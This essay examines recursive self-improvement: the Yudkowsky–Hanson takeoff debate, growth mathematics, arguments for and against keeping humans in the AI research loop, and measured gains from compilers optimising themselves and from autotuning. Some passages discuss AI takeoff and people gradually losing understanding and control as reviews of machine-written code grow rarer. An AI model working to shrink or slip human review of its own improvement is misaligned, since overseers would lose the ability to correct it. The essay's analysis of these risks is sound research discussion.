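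Suppose that chip speed doubles after every 18 months of research. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months, but the engineers then run twice as fast and need only 9 months for the next, then 4.5, and so on. Any number of doublings therefore fits into 36 months. If the engineers speed up continuously instead of in jumps, the limit is about 26 months.

Nothing physical can compute infinitely fast, and Yudkowsky did not think equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI. The engineers would also run into hard problems. If they were running 100 times as fast as people, a problem that would take people ten years of research to solve would delay them by about five weeks.

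Weaker feedback gives very different curves. In these examples, y always starts at 1:

| Speed of progress, dy/dt | Resulting curve | Level at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 − y (gains run out at 2) | 2 − e^(−t) | 2.0 |
| 1 (no feedback) | 1 + t | 11 |
| √y (weak feedback) | (1 + t/2)² | 36 |
| y (compound interest) | e^t | About 22,000 |
| e^y (chip engineers) | −ln(1/e − t) | Infinite by t = 0.37 |

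With a speed of √y, growth continues forever, but the percentage growth rate keeps falling. Such weak feedback still helps, though growth is far slower than with compound interest. Yudkowsky told Hanson that when returns are this weak, the version with feedback would be slower than the original, but that is wrong for this example because the original, √t, has reached only about 3.2 at t = 10.

The table also shows that "flatline or FOOM" does not follow from the mathematics. If the speed of progress is y raised to some power, growth reaches infinity in a finite time only when the power is above 1. Any power between 0 and 1 gives progress that neither stops nor explodes. Yudkowsky's claim makes more sense as one about timescales. A process that doubles every minute looks like an explosion to people, and one that doubles every thousand years looks flat, even though both are exponential. He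 argued that people would experience only a narrow range of speeds as steady progress, and that an AI would probably miss it. The equations cannot support this guess about speed. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* similarly objected that if the process is too irregular for quantitative predictions, as Yudkowsky said, he had no basis for calling a slow takeoff unlikely.

He said what would count against his view. He would consider himself partly wrong if people smoothly improved an AI that was bad at changing itself until it reached average human ability. He would be more clearly wrong if they took it well past the cleverest humans and it still did not begin to improve itself rapidly, or if an AI improved itself from stupidity to the level of a very clever human and then stopped. Language models have mostly followed the smooth path, with people training one version after another. But the models now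 write much of the code for this work, so they contribute to their own development.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson thought that Yudkowsky had shown only that explosive growth was conceivable. He compared the argument to a business plan based on many models of future demand. In nearly all of them, demand grows either much more slowly or much faster than the interest rate. In the fast models, a million-dollar investment returns billions, so the plan looks attractive even if the chance of a fast model being right is only 0.1 per cent. But very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. Hanson concluded that finding a model in which growth explodes "says little about if it will actually happen".

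Hanson also thought that the word "recursive" obscured the difficulty. It can mean accelerating growth, and whether any real system is recursive in that sense is an open question. It can also mean a loop in which each kind of growth helps the next. Many ordinary systems are recursive in this second sense, but whether their growth accelerates remains open. Better transport, for example, lets people trade over larger areas and so specialise more, including in making transport better. He added that people take the easiest gains first, which slows such loops.

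Hanson (2010), in *Is the City-ularity Near?*, gave a different reason for doubt by comparing minds to cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organised the city, but nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and suddenly build one far better than all others. Hanson believed that minds, like cities, work well because a great many interdependent details are right. His disagreement with Yudkowsky depends largely on whether AI improves through a few general insights or many separate improvements. An AI could use a powerful insight on its next problem, but correcting a thousand details might not make the next thousand any easier.

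Yudkowsky replied that most AIs would fail to take off, just as most start-ups fail, but that Microsoft and Google showed explosive growth was possible. He attributed many of the diminishing returns in human economies to bad incentives, taxes and the difficulty of running large organisations, which would not affect a single mind. This answers the comparison with business better than it answers the point about easy gains, since a single mind would also make the easy gains first.

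His stronger reply was that extending past trends also requires an assumption. Chip progress in 2008 came from engineers whose brains were not getting faster, so the trend could not show what would happen if they were. He also said that he used "recursion" to describe the difference between two versions of a system, one of which feeds its output back into the process that produces it, rather than to label some systems and not others. He wanted to know, as with Intel's computers, whether extra output would speed up progress tremendously or only by a fraction.

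Hanson asked where "fractional" ended and "tremendous" began. He could imagine a definition in a very simple model but did not see how to apply it to realistic ones. In the equations above, the dividing line for an explosion is a power of 1. Finding the power for a real program would require measuring how its rate of improvement changes as it gets better. Neither man had such measurements for an AI, because no AI in 2008 could do much useful work on its own design.

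## The view that people and tools improve together and the human share shrinks

In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tim Tyler argued that people and their machines already form a system that redesigns itself. He thought an intelligence explosion required only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, not a machine that surpasses people at everything, as Good had proposed. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, and each new processor goes into the computers that help design the next. When a critic objected that programs could not make themselves better at rewriting themselves, Tyler answered that they could not do it without people.

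### Programming, one piece at a time

Tyler learned to program in machine code on a computer with 32 kilobytes of memory, most of which was used for the screen. He spent much of his time squeezing programs into the rest. High-level languages and their compilers later took over most of this work. He saw programming as many tasks that machines could take over one by one. Compilers automate assembly, the writing of individual machine instructions. Refactoring tools automate restructuring, and unit tests automate testing by running small parts of a program and comparing the results with the right answers.

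Renaming a function is a simple example of refactoring. Suppose an online shop's program has a function called "total" that adds up the prices in a basket, and 300 other places in the code use it. A programmer wants to rename it "basket_total". An ordinary search-and-replace would also change a different function called "total" that counts stock, and the word "total" on customers' receipts. A refactoring tool analyses the program's structure to find which function each use of the name refers to, and changes only those that refer to the basket function. The program then behaves as before.

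Tyler preferred this example to compilation because programmers can refactor the same code repeatedly as it grows, whereas "you can't compile a compiled version of a program very many times". Programmers had also been running refactoring tools on the tools' own source code since the early days of the Smalltalk language. Yudkowsky thought that self-optimising compilers lacked insight into their own design. Tyler replied in *What I Think, If Not Why* that insight was a matter of degree. He said that refactoring tools had gained it in a vast number of small pieces over decades, and that he had seen no sudden jumps while working on them.

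This is good evidence that refactoring tools improved gradually, but "insight" overstates what they gained. The renaming tool can trace every use of a name without representing what a basket is. As one reader pointed out, people also wrote the code for each small step, so the record can't show how fast the steps would come if machines wrote it. Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed the change would be instantaneous. He cared about whether it would be fast enough for one AI project to pull far ahead of the others. Tyler rightly called this "a totally different issue", since decades of slow progress could come before a fast final stage.

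### How people would leave the loop

Tyler expected machine "code wizards" to be writing most of the code before people left the loop. Progress would already be rapid by then, so it would not suddenly speed up when people left. He expected people to monitor the machines through regular code reviews for a while, then require them less and less often as they gained confidence in the results.

In a talk about companies, Tyler explained why he expected this route to beat an all-machine project. A company improves itself over time, and although its human brains are hard to upgrade, it can automate their work one person at a time. Meanwhile, it can use people for whatever they still do better than machines, which an all-machine system can't.

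The share of code that machines write is a poor measure of how much the human share of the work has shrunk. In *Against The Singularity*, Tyler noted that computers already wrote most of the world's machine code. Compilers produced it, and programmers had moved on to writing source code. Language models now write much of the source code too, but people may again have moved to another part of the job.

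How much time people take up matters more for speed. Suppose a machine needs an hour to make and test a change, then waits 24 hours for a review, so each cycle takes 25 hours. The average falls to 3.4 hours if people review every tenth change, 1.24 hours if they review every hundredth, and one hour if they review none. Tyler was therefore right that the last step need not matter much. But the first step, from reviewing every change to reviewing every tenth, is one a company could take in an afternoon, and it makes the loop about seven times as fast.

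Progress can depend on people even when they directly supply little of it. Suppose people keep supplying improvements, and each gain leads machines to make a further gain k times as large, where k is the return coefficient. A human gain of 1 then leads to a total gain of 1/(1 − k), so people directly supply a fraction 1 − k of the progress. That fraction is half when k is 0.5 and one per cent when k is 0.99, but in both cases progress dies away if people stop. With k at 0.99, the gains would halve only about every 69 rounds, so the process could look self-sustaining for some time after people had left. One reader of the 2008 debate suspected that the period with k between 0.3 and 1 might last decades, with people important throughout.

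### Engelbart's mouse and Intel's computers

Hanson opens his published debate with Yudkowsky by describing tools that improve one another in a cycle. He thought Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had come closest to exploiting such a cycle deliberately. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and his team later developed hypertext and networked computers. Yudkowsky agreed that people use tools to build better tools, but he doubted that this changed the pace much.

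Yudkowsky wrote in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that Engelbart was "not recursive enough". Engelbart's inventions made engineers faster, but not by enough to bring the next inventions much closer. If a tool saves 2 per cent of an engineer's time, a successor that would have taken 50 weeks takes 49, and the engineer still does nearly all the work.

The thought experiment about giving Intel's engineers older or newer computers was aimed at Tyler. Yudkowsky cast him as "our strawman", who keeps repeating that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip, is already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Tyler said he had not written those words but would happily defend them.

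One reader replied that engineers could hardly design a modern chip on computers from 1998. They have to simulate a chip before making it, to catch errors in its logic, and the simulation takes more computing power than the chip itself has. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old computers together, at a cost still small compared with its income. The former Intel employee who had disputed his original guess explained that this would be difficult because software that ran well on many processors at once was hard to write and much harder to change, and few people could do it.

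The same reader's account shows that strong feedback can be hard to see. Design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips had become hundreds of times more complex. Faster computers had made the harder designs possible, but anyone looking only at cycle length would think the computers had made no difference. With much less computing power, Intel would have had to design more cautiously and leave wider margins for timing errors.

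Slow laboratory work limits how much time faster design can save. If a new generation of chips needed a year of design followed by a year of laboratory work, computers that made design a hundred times as fast would cut the total from 24 months to just over 12. Even faster computers would save little more time. Yudkowsky's general point therefore holds despite his mistake about Intel, because a tool can transform one stage of the work without greatly changing the overall pace.

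Tyler replied that Yudkowsky was doing "the wrong sum". He said Intel's chips had only a minor direct effect on work inside Intel, but they also helped the people who wrote its software tools, built its monitors and put useful information online. He counted all of this as one self-improving system. He applied the same reasoning to intelligence, imagining someone who photographs an IQ test with her phone, sends it to people in India who solve such tests for a living, and gets a ridiculously high score.

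When the system is defined this broadly, the claim is almost certainly true but hard to test, because little is left outside the system to hold fixed. Another reader wondered how much of Moore's Law came simply from the growing number of researchers working on chips. Tyler counts those researchers as part of the improving system, but anyone asking whether code can improve without people would count them as an outside input.

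*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a narrower, more workable boundary. Its mathematical model covers the AI models that help with research and the processes that produce their successors, and it can include human researchers. The model separates how much a better AI raises research productivity from how long the benefit takes to arrive. Slow human review lengthens the delay, but the loop can be highly closed even with a lot of human participation if the system evaluates and integrates the AI's contributions efficiently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also allows recursive improvement to run through people, agents and automatic evaluators together. It adds that growing AI participation does not by itself show that the improvement is sustained, and that any claim of autonomy must specify where and how much people are involved.

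### Karpathy's continuum

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led computer vision at Tesla, holds a view much like Tyler's. In October 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw "a continuum of this recursive self-improvement", running from code editors and type checkers (which catch mistakes such as adding a number to a name) to AI agents. He included search engines because engineers use them. He described an "autonomy slider" that moves as machines take over more of the low-level work and people move to more abstract tasks. He said an intelligence explosion had been under way for decades. By contrast, Chen and colleagues describe a scale of AI autonomy from Anthropic that starts with people writing all the code before 2023, which leaves out compilers.

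Karpathy expected economic growth to stay near its usual 2 per cent a year with AI. Patel objected that an AI able to replace a worker would be labour itself, like billions of extra people, and so would differ from every earlier productivity tool. Karpathy replied that computers had replaced labour too, since calculation was once a job. Pointing to past tools does not answer Patel's objection, which resembles Yudkowsky's distinction between engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them.

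Karpathy's better evidence for gradual progress came from an experiment in which he rebuilt a 1989 neural network that recognised handwritten digits and improved it with algorithms from the following 33 years. The newer algorithms halved its error rate. To go further, he needed ten times as much training data and much more computation. He concluded that everything has to improve together, with no single ingredient dominating.

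Yet his opinion of coding agents changed quickly. In the same interview, he said agents had been little help with the unusual parts of nanochat, his program of about 8,000 lines that covers every stage of making a small chatbot. He had written his own routine for keeping eight graphics chips in step, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy places the turning point in December 2025. In April, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted him as writing that the best coding model OpenAI sells could work for an hour and "coherently restructure an entire code base".

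Refactoring, Tyler's own example, jumped ahead because of general language models rather than through the thousands more small additions to refactoring tools that he had expected. A renaming tool follows strict rules that preserve a program's behaviour, but a language model that restructures a program may break it. Karpathy partly attributes the models' progress to training on results that a machine can check, such as whether unit tests pass. Programmers had developed automatic tests to save themselves work, and these later helped to train the models. Automating one part of programming therefore did help to automate the next, as Tyler's account predicts.

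### Whether people should stay

People are still involved, but that does not mean they should be. Tyler expected them to leave, and unsentimentally described the human brain as a "convenient stepping stone" for companies to use and then discard. Karpathy thought the most likely outcome was that people would gradually lose understanding and control, and said this made him nervous. His worry also applies to Tyler's code reviews, which could become rarer because people have good reason to trust the machines, or because nobody understands the code well enough to object.

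In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, argue that AI companies should aim for "co-improvement", in which people and AI systems do AI research together, instead of trying to remove people from it as soon as possible. They propose building benchmarks for collaboration on research tasks such as choosing problems, designing experiments and analysing errors, and training models to do well on them, much as companies have done for coding. They expect such systems eventually to be capable of improving themselves, but they want people to take part at every step.

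Weston and Foerster argue that keeping people involved would be both faster and safer. It would be faster because people and AI systems are good at different things, and because past breakthroughs took people a great deal of work on both data and methods. It would be safer because people could correct a badly chosen goal along the way. The argument about speed is weaker. They expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, and people who have fallen far behind may mostly cause delays. The case for keeping them involved would then depend on safety.

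Their paper has no experiment comparing the two approaches. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on what people contribute. The team ran an AI research system for 34 days on a public biology challenge to predict how unfamiliar human cell lines respond when researchers suppress particular genes. The official grader accepted only two entries a day, so the agents built a local substitute and used it to score 4,550 experiments. The official score rose from 0.1041 to 0.2342, which put the final entry 123rd of 1,458 teams on the validation leaderboard. The campaign cost about $7,703.

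The researcher's most valuable contribution was noticing that one of the six measures in the official score had been zero for every entry. The measure gave no credit to predictions with errors above a fixed threshold, so the agents could not tell whether they were getting closer. At the researcher's prompting, the system added the raw error to its local scoring, and the largest gain of the campaign followed. Wang and colleagues found that interpreting official results in this way helped more than suggesting methods, and that a few short messages a day were enough. The agents followed written rules after being given them once, but the researcher had to keep repeating judgements about where to focus effort.

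The researcher also held the system back. Early on, every official entry needed human approval, and the agents held off submitting until they had one that looked clearly better. A week passed with only one official result and no new best. Later, the agents produced a new best after almost a day without a human message.

People did more than send a few short messages, because the system's developers were also rewriting its harness during the campaign, although the underlying language models stayed the same. There was no matching run without people, so the campaign can't show that collaboration was faster than full autonomy would have been. It does show how much one observation can help when the evaluator misses a problem. An agent that learned to look for measures stuck at zero could have made the same observation, and Weston and Foerster's argument about speed would then lose one of its best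 examples.

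## What happens when a compiler optimises itself

Developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so it can compile its own source code. This is one of the simplest real cases of a program improving itself, and developers have measured the results carefully. In 2008, Yudkowsky used it as an example of self-improvement that stops after one step.

His argument starts from the rule that an optimising compiler must not change what a program computes. A compiler computes machine code, so the optimised compiler must turn any source code into the same machine code as the original did. It runs faster but is no better at finding optimisations, and if it then compiles itself, it produces an exact copy.

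In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky told Hanson that a process feeding back on itself can stall "for a billion years" if its output is flat or bounded. He said this is why self-optimising compilers do not "go FOOM".

### Compiling GCC three times

GCC, a widely used free compiler for C, C++ and other languages, goes through this process in every standard build. According to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, a page of its documentation, the build has three stages:

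1. The compiler already on the computer translates GCC's source code. The result is the stage 1 compiler.
2. The stage 1 compiler translates the same source code, which gives the stage 2 compiler.
3. The stage 2 compiler translates the same source code again, which gives stage 3.

Suppose the new version of GCC has a rule for moving multiplications out of loops, and the old compiler on the computer does not. The stage 1 compiler can apply the rule to other programs, but its own loops still contain unnecessary multiplications because the old compiler translated them. Stage 1 removes these multiplications while building stage 2, so stage 2 runs faster. Stage 2 has the same rule and starts from the same source code, so it has nothing further to remove when it builds stage 3.

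The build system then checks that the machine code from stages 2 and 3 matches. GCC should produce the same files "regardless of how it itself was compiled", so this check routinely tests Yudkowsky's claim. OSDev Wiki's *Building GCC*, written for people who make their own operating systems, explains that a mismatch means there is a bug in a compiler. A stage 3 compiler that ran faster than stage 2 would therefore be a sign of a bug. GCC's installation manual recommends building the compiler with itself because this tests it more thoroughly and because the result "could also have better performance", though any such improvement would appear at stage 2.

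### A compiler that runs out of time

Yudkowsky noticed an exception to his own argument. A compiler might have too many possible optimisations to try them all, and stop after an hour with whatever it has found. A faster version would get further in the same hour, so its output could be better. Such a compiler would fail GCC's comparison, because its output would depend on its speed.

In Yudkowsky's example, the original compiler finds optimisations that make its own code 20 per cent faster. In an hour, the new version does as much searching as the original does in 1.2 hours. If the gain is proportional to the amount of searching, an assumption he called unrealistic, the next compiler is 1.2 × 20 = 24 per cent faster than the original. The one after that is 1.24 × 20 = 24.8 per cent faster. The speeds relative to the original are therefore 1.20, 1.24 and 1.248, and they level off at 1.25.

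Each gain is a fifth of the last, so the return coefficient, k, is 0.2. The final speed is the sum of the original speed and all the gains:

S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Multiplying both sides by k gives the same series without the 1 at the start, so S − kS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − k). For k = 0.2, that is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The formula holds only for k below 1, because at 1 or above there is no limit. (The first gain happens to equal k here. If it is some other amount, g, the limit is 1 + g/(1 − k).)

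It is more realistic to assume that returns diminish, since a sensible search tries the most promising optimisations first. Suppose an hour's search by the original compiler still makes it 20 per cent faster, but each doubling of the search adds only 2 percentage points. A compiler that is 1.2 times as fast does 1.2 times as much searching in an hour, which is about a quarter of a doubling, so it adds about half a percentage point. Its speed then levels off at about 1.205 times the original.

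| Compiler | k = 0.2 | k = 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 | Each doubling adds 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After 1 round | 1.20 | 1.90 | 2 | 2.10 | 1.200 |
| After 2 rounds | 1.24 | 2.71 | 3 | 3.31 | 1.205 |
| After 3 rounds | 1.248 | 3.44 | 4 | 4.64 | 1.205 |
| After 10 rounds | 1.25 | 6.86 | 11 | 18.5 | 1.205 |
| Limit | 1.25 | 10 | None | None | 1.205 |

In the first column, the original compiler could have produced the same final result without any self-improvement by searching for 75 minutes instead of an hour. In the last column, running the original on a computer 1,000 times as fast, an example of raising the level from outside, would still produce a compiler only about 1.40 times as fast.

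The columns with no limit can't describe a real compiler for long, because a compiler always needs some time to read its input and write its output. They show the returns needed for growth to continue. A compiler whose searching is proportional to its speed would have to double its speed in the first round.

### Recording how the compiler runs

The 20 per cent in Yudkowsky's example was invented, but developers have since measured how much faster real compilers become when optimised using data from their own runs. The main technique is profile-guided optimisation (PGO), which Woerister (2020) describes in three steps in *Exploring PGO for the Rust compiler*. Developers build a version of the program that counts what it does, run it on typical work, and compile the original source again with the counts, or profile, as a guide.

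The profile gives the compiler information that is hard to work out from source code. For example, a program may check for a missing file every time it starts, although the file is almost never missing. A profile shows how rarely the error-handling code runs, so the compiler can move that code elsewhere and put the instructions that run often next to each other. This helps because a processor keeps a small number of instructions in very fast memory, called the instruction cache, and has to wait when the next instruction is not there.

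The recommended typical work for Clang, the LLVM project's C and C++ compiler, includes building Clang itself. According to LLVM's guide to the process, users have cut compile times by 20 per cent. The compiler applies the same rules as before, but with new information from the profile. Yudkowsky's argument still applies, because the faster Clang should translate other programs in the same way as the slower one did.

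### Rearranging the finished program

Some opportunities to optimise code appear only after compilation. BOLT, a tool developed at Facebook, works on finished machine code. It samples which branches a program follows while running, reconstructs the possible paths through each function, and rearranges the code so that the common paths run straight through. One large Facebook program had 148.2 megabytes of machine code, and BOLT packed most of the frequently used parts into about 4 megabytes (Panchenko, Auler and colleagues, *BOLT*, 2018).

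In the paper's example of what PGO can miss, a function does one thing with positive numbers and another with negative ones. One part of the program always passes it positive numbers, another always passes it negative ones, and both run equally often. To avoid the overhead of calling the function, the compiler copies its code into both places. If the profile refers to the original source, it shows a 50:50 split, which does not help the compiler arrange either copy. BOLT has separate data for each copy, so it can arrange both correctly. When Panchenko and colleagues looked for badly arranged code in Clang's busiest functions, they found that most cases came from this kind of copying.

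BOLT sped up a full build of Clang by 15.0 per cent when applied to a copy of Clang that already had PGO and link-time optimisation (LTO), which optimises across separately compiled files. With GCC, BOLT's improvement over PGO alone was 7.45 per cent. The largest gain in the compiler tests was 52.1 per cent, for a compiler built without PGO or LTO.

### How much faster compilers become

LLVM's *Optimizing Clang* gives timings for Clang building its own source code after each improvement. Woerister timed the Rust compiler on real programs. In *Building a Host-Tuned GCC to Make GCC Compile Faster*, the programmer peter0x44 combined PGO with stronger optimisation and instructions suited to a particular processor. A daily.dev summary gives the results for four large programs.

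| Compiler | Improvement tested | Job | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clang 7 | PGO and LTO | Building Clang | 20% (253.32 to 202.72 seconds) |
| Clang 7 | BOLT, after PGO and LTO | Building Clang | 11% (202.72 to 180.11 seconds) |
| Clang 7 | BOLT, after PGO and LTO | Building the database program mysqld | 7% (136.06 to 126.10 seconds) |
| Rust compiler | PGO | Building real programs | 10–16% |
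| GCC 16 | PGO and two other options | Building four programs | 12–24% |

Together, the three techniques made Clang about 1.41 times as fast at building itself. Yakubova and Meijer (2025), in *BOLT'ed Clang*, found that the same combination sped up the newer Clang 20 by 27 per cent on 64-bit Arm processors. Phoronix's *LLVM Now Using PGO For Building x86_64 Windows Release Binaries* reports that PGO alone made Clang builds about 22 per cent faster on Windows.

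These figures depend partly on what developers measure. Woerister was initially disappointed because PGO made the Rust compiler execute only about 5 per cent fewer instructions. The first timings looked much better, but he did not trust them because each test had run only once. He repeated each test twenty times, and the larger savings in time remained. He suggested that time fell more than the instruction count because the processor was making better use of its instruction cache. All his timings came from one computer, so other processors might give different results.

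The Clang measurements support that explanation. With BOLT, Clang executed almost exactly as many instructions as before, but instruction-cache misses fell from 22 to 15 per thousand instructions. The optimised compiler was doing nearly the same work with fewer delays in fetching instructions, and its method of compiling programs had not improved.

The improvement can be well worth the time it takes. peter0x44 took 72 minutes to build the specially tuned GCC on a laptop. If it cuts compile time by 12 to 24 per cent, it saves 72 minutes over work that would have taken the old compiler five to ten hours. The Rust project now uses both PGO and BOLT for the compiler it distributes, and Rust's *Optimized build of the compiler* puts the gain from such profile-based techniques at up to 15 per cent.

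One reader had predicted results of roughly this size in the 2008 debate. Microsoft's C++ compilers already offered PGO as their highest level of optimisation, and the reader called the likely gains "worthwhile but modest and not FOOM-worthy".

### What a second round adds

A second round with the same source code and profile should add nothing, because the faster Clang applies the same rules to the same information. It should produce another copy of itself, as GCC does between stages 2 and 3, which would make k zero.

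Relative to Clang's original speed, PGO and LTO added 25 percentage points and BOLT then added another 16, or about 0.63 times as much. This ratio is not evidence of a much higher k, because the first gain did not cause the second. BOLT saved over 50 seconds when LLVM applied it to ordinary Clang, but only 22.61 seconds after PGO and LTO, which had already made some of the same improvements.

A better test is to collect a new profile from the optimised compiler, which may reveal something that the first profile missed. Clang has an option for this. Developers make one profile, use it to decide which functions to copy into their callers, and then profile the program again so that each copy has its own counts. aaupov (2023), in a guide to profiling in LLVM, wrote that the second profile should in theory leave nothing for BOLT to improve, but that BOLT still finds some gains. In *Speedup of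 clang build with PGO and BOLT on AArch64* (2025), a discussion on LLVM's forum, one user tried the second profile on Clang and saw no large speed-up, and the result was slower than a version built with a simpler kind of PGO that uses one profile.

Repeated profiling can undo earlier gains. *Profile-guided optimization*, part of the Go programming language's documentation, explains how this could happen. The first profile shows that a function takes up a lot of time, so the compiler optimises it. The function is then so fast that it no longer stands out in the second profile, so the compiler doesn't optimise it in the next build, and it becomes slow again. The Go developers therefore chose a cautious form of PGO. They call the cycle of releasing, profiling and rebuilding a program a "closed loop", but they designed it to keep the speed steady from one build to the next.

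Google engineers saw similar swings when they repeatedly profiled and rebuilt some of the company's programs. Most of the programs alternated between faster and slower builds until the engineers changed how the compiler used the profiles. After that, later rounds tended to do slightly better than the first, because each new build gave more detail about which parts of the program called which functions. The engineers expected this extra benefit to shrink after a few rounds, once no busy functions worth copying remained, so the feedback is real but each gain leads to a smaller one.

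BOLT avoids building on its own output. LLVM's *BOLT Address Translation (BAT)* explains that developers can collect a profile from a program BOLT has already rearranged, but that BOLT translates the profile back to fit the original program. It then starts again from the original, with newer information about how people use the program. This helps if their habits have changed, but it does not give BOLT any new ways to rearrange code.

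### Where further gains come from

Compilers keep getting faster, but people make many of the changes between rounds. Some of the gains come from better profiles. In *Speeding up the Rust compiler without changing its code*, kobzol (2022) changed the set of programs used to profile part of the Rust compiler. This reduced the number of instructions by an average of 2.48 per cent, and kobzol stopped adding programs when the returns began to diminish. LLVM's developers added a profile of Clang building mysqld to the profile of Clang building itself. The time to build mysqld fell from 126.10 to 124.74 seconds, with no loss of speed on Clang's own code.

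Other gains come from new versions of the compiler's source code. Nethercote (2025), in *How to speed up the Rust compiler in December 2025*, describes a change that made the compiler skip a calculation when it did not need the result. This cut the number of instructions by more than 3 per cent in the best case. He also reports that when the Rust developers moved to LLVM 21, a new version of the software that generates Rust's machine code, the average number of instructions fell by 1.70 per cent but the average running time rose by 0.26 per cent.

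When people add a useful new rule to a compiler, the compiler can apply it to its own code for a one-time gain in speed. The extra speed does little to help anyone think of the next rule.

Yudkowsky's argument applies to compilers because they must preserve the meaning of the code they translate, including their own. A compiler that repeatedly optimises itself with the same rules and information therefore gains only once. A program that may change its own method does not have to produce the same output after each round, so we can't use the argument to predict whether it would keep improving. A compiler that could invent its own optimisation rules would be one such program, and researchers have tried to build systems that evolve or learn these rules.

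## What autotuning and automated program search have achieved

Most of these systems make choices that programmers have left open, such as which existing optimisation rules to apply and in what order. Unlike a compiler that compiles itself, an autotuner can keep finding improvements after the first round, but only while its search space still contains something better.

### How an autotuner works

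OpenTuner, a free framework for building autotuners, makes it easy to see what people do and what the machine does. Ansel, Kamil and colleagues (2014), in *OpenTuner*, give a 65-line example that looks for the best GCC settings for a program that draws three-dimensional scenes:

1. A person lists the adjustable choices. In this case they are GCC's four general optimisation levels, 176 flags that can be on, off or left at their default, and 145 numerical parameters, each with a permitted range.
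2. A person writes a short function that compiles the program with given settings, runs it and returns the time it took.
3. Until the time is up, the tuner calls the function on settings that it picks at random or by altering ones that did well, and it keeps the fastest. Some tuners also fit a statistical model that predicts the speed of untried settings, so that they need to run only the promising ones.

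Trying every combination of compiler flags is impossible in practice. A hundred on-off flags have 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations, and testing one per second would take about 4 × 10^22 years. A computer a thousand times as fast could cover only ten more flags in the same time. OpenTuner's full list of GCC options has about 10^806 combinations.

### From libraries to whole compilers

Autotuning began with narrow jobs that people understood well. ATLAS, from the late 1990s, generates routines for multiplying matrices. Its designers knew that a processor should work through a large matrix in blocks small enough to fit in its fast memory, and ATLAS found the best block sizes for each processor by trying them. FFTW tunes Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies. People wrote a set of small solvers, and the tuner searched for the best way to combine them on a given machine.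 Such generators could produce matrix routines that outperformed those chip makers had tuned by hand.

Researchers then applied the same idea to ordinary compilers and called it iterative compilation. In an early case study, *Iterative Compilation in a Non-linear Optimisation Space*, a simple search came within 0.3 per cent of the best possible running time after visiting less than 0.25 per cent of the search space. People had already chosen the transformations and restricted their range.

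Fursin, Kashnikov and colleagues (2011), in *Milepost GCC*, tested 1,000 combinations of 88 optimisations in GCC, a full production compiler, switching each on or off at random and running the results on a set of small benchmark programs. Compared with GCC's highest standard setting, the best combinations made the programs 1.33 times as fast on average on Intel processors, 1.40 times on AMD and 1.15 times on ARC, a simpler embedded processor. GCC's standard settings have to suit many programs and processors, and some of the optimisations they switch on did nothing for particular programs or slowed them down.

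Most of the gain came early. Averaged over programs and processors, 70 trials were enough to reach 95 per cent of the speed-up available after 1,000. Applied to the Intel average, this gives the following rough curve:

| Random settings tried | Speed relative to GCC's highest standard setting | Chance of having tried one of the best 1% of settings | Chance of having tried one of the best 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
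| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 70 | About 1.26 | 51% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 1.33 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The first 70 trials add about 26 percentage points and the next 930 add only 7. The last two columns help to explain why. If a fraction p of all settings is good enough, n random trials will include at least one good setting with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. This probability does not depend on the size of the space, so a short random search can do well even among 10^26 combinations. But reaching the best 0.1 per cent takes about ten times as many trials as reaching the best 1 per cent, and the extra speed may be slight.

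Even 70 trials are a lot for a program that somebody compiles every day, so Fursin and colleagues trained a model to predict good settings instead. They described each piece of code with 56 numbers, such as how many branches and instructions it had, and the model suggested settings that had worked for similar code. After a few weeks of training, its settings reduced running time on the ARC processor by 11 per cent. Searching had given a 1.15-fold speed-up, or a 13 per cent reduction, so the model achieved most of the benefit without a new search for each program. The model learned which optimisations suited which code, but people had written GCC's optimisations and chosen the 56 numbers.

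OpenTuner's contribution was to run several search methods at once and give more trials to whichever was finding improvements. Ansel and colleagues used it to make four programs run between 1.15 and 2.82 times as fast as they did with GCC's highest standard setting. The largest speed-up was for a simple matrix multiplication, and three compiler flags accounted for 83 per cent of it. One of those flags lets the compiler rearrange arithmetic, which can change how results are rounded, so the faster program might not give exactly the same answers. The tuner still found speed-ups without such flags. The smallest gain was for a Fourier transform that programmers had already optimised by hand. The tuner mostly switched off GCC's optimisations for that program because they interfered with the handwritten ones.

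OpenTuner's developers also tested it on Halide, an image-processing language in which experts write a "schedule" that specifies the order in which to compute the parts of an image and what to keep in memory. OpenTuner's schedules matched or beat the experts' on all three test programs. People first had to design a special way of representing schedules, because a simpler one produced mostly meaningless candidates. Halide once had its own autotuner, but Halide's developers removed it because it had become too complex to maintain.

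### Tuners that build part of their own search space

Deep-learning programs spend most of their time on a few operations on large arrays of numbers. TVM, a compiler for such programs, originally needed an expert to write a template for each operation. A template might split certain loops into blocks and leave the block sizes for the tuner to choose. By 2020, TVM had more than 15,000 lines of templates, and the number grew with each new operation and type of chip.

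*Ansor* (Zheng, Jia and colleagues, 2020) replaced the templates with six general rules for ordinary processors and two more for graphics chips. One rule splits an operation's loops into several levels of blocks if the operation uses the same data many times. Another merges such an operation with the next one if the next one is simple. Ansor applies the rules in every permitted way, which usually produces fewer than ten outlines of a program, each with a vast number of ways to fill in the details.

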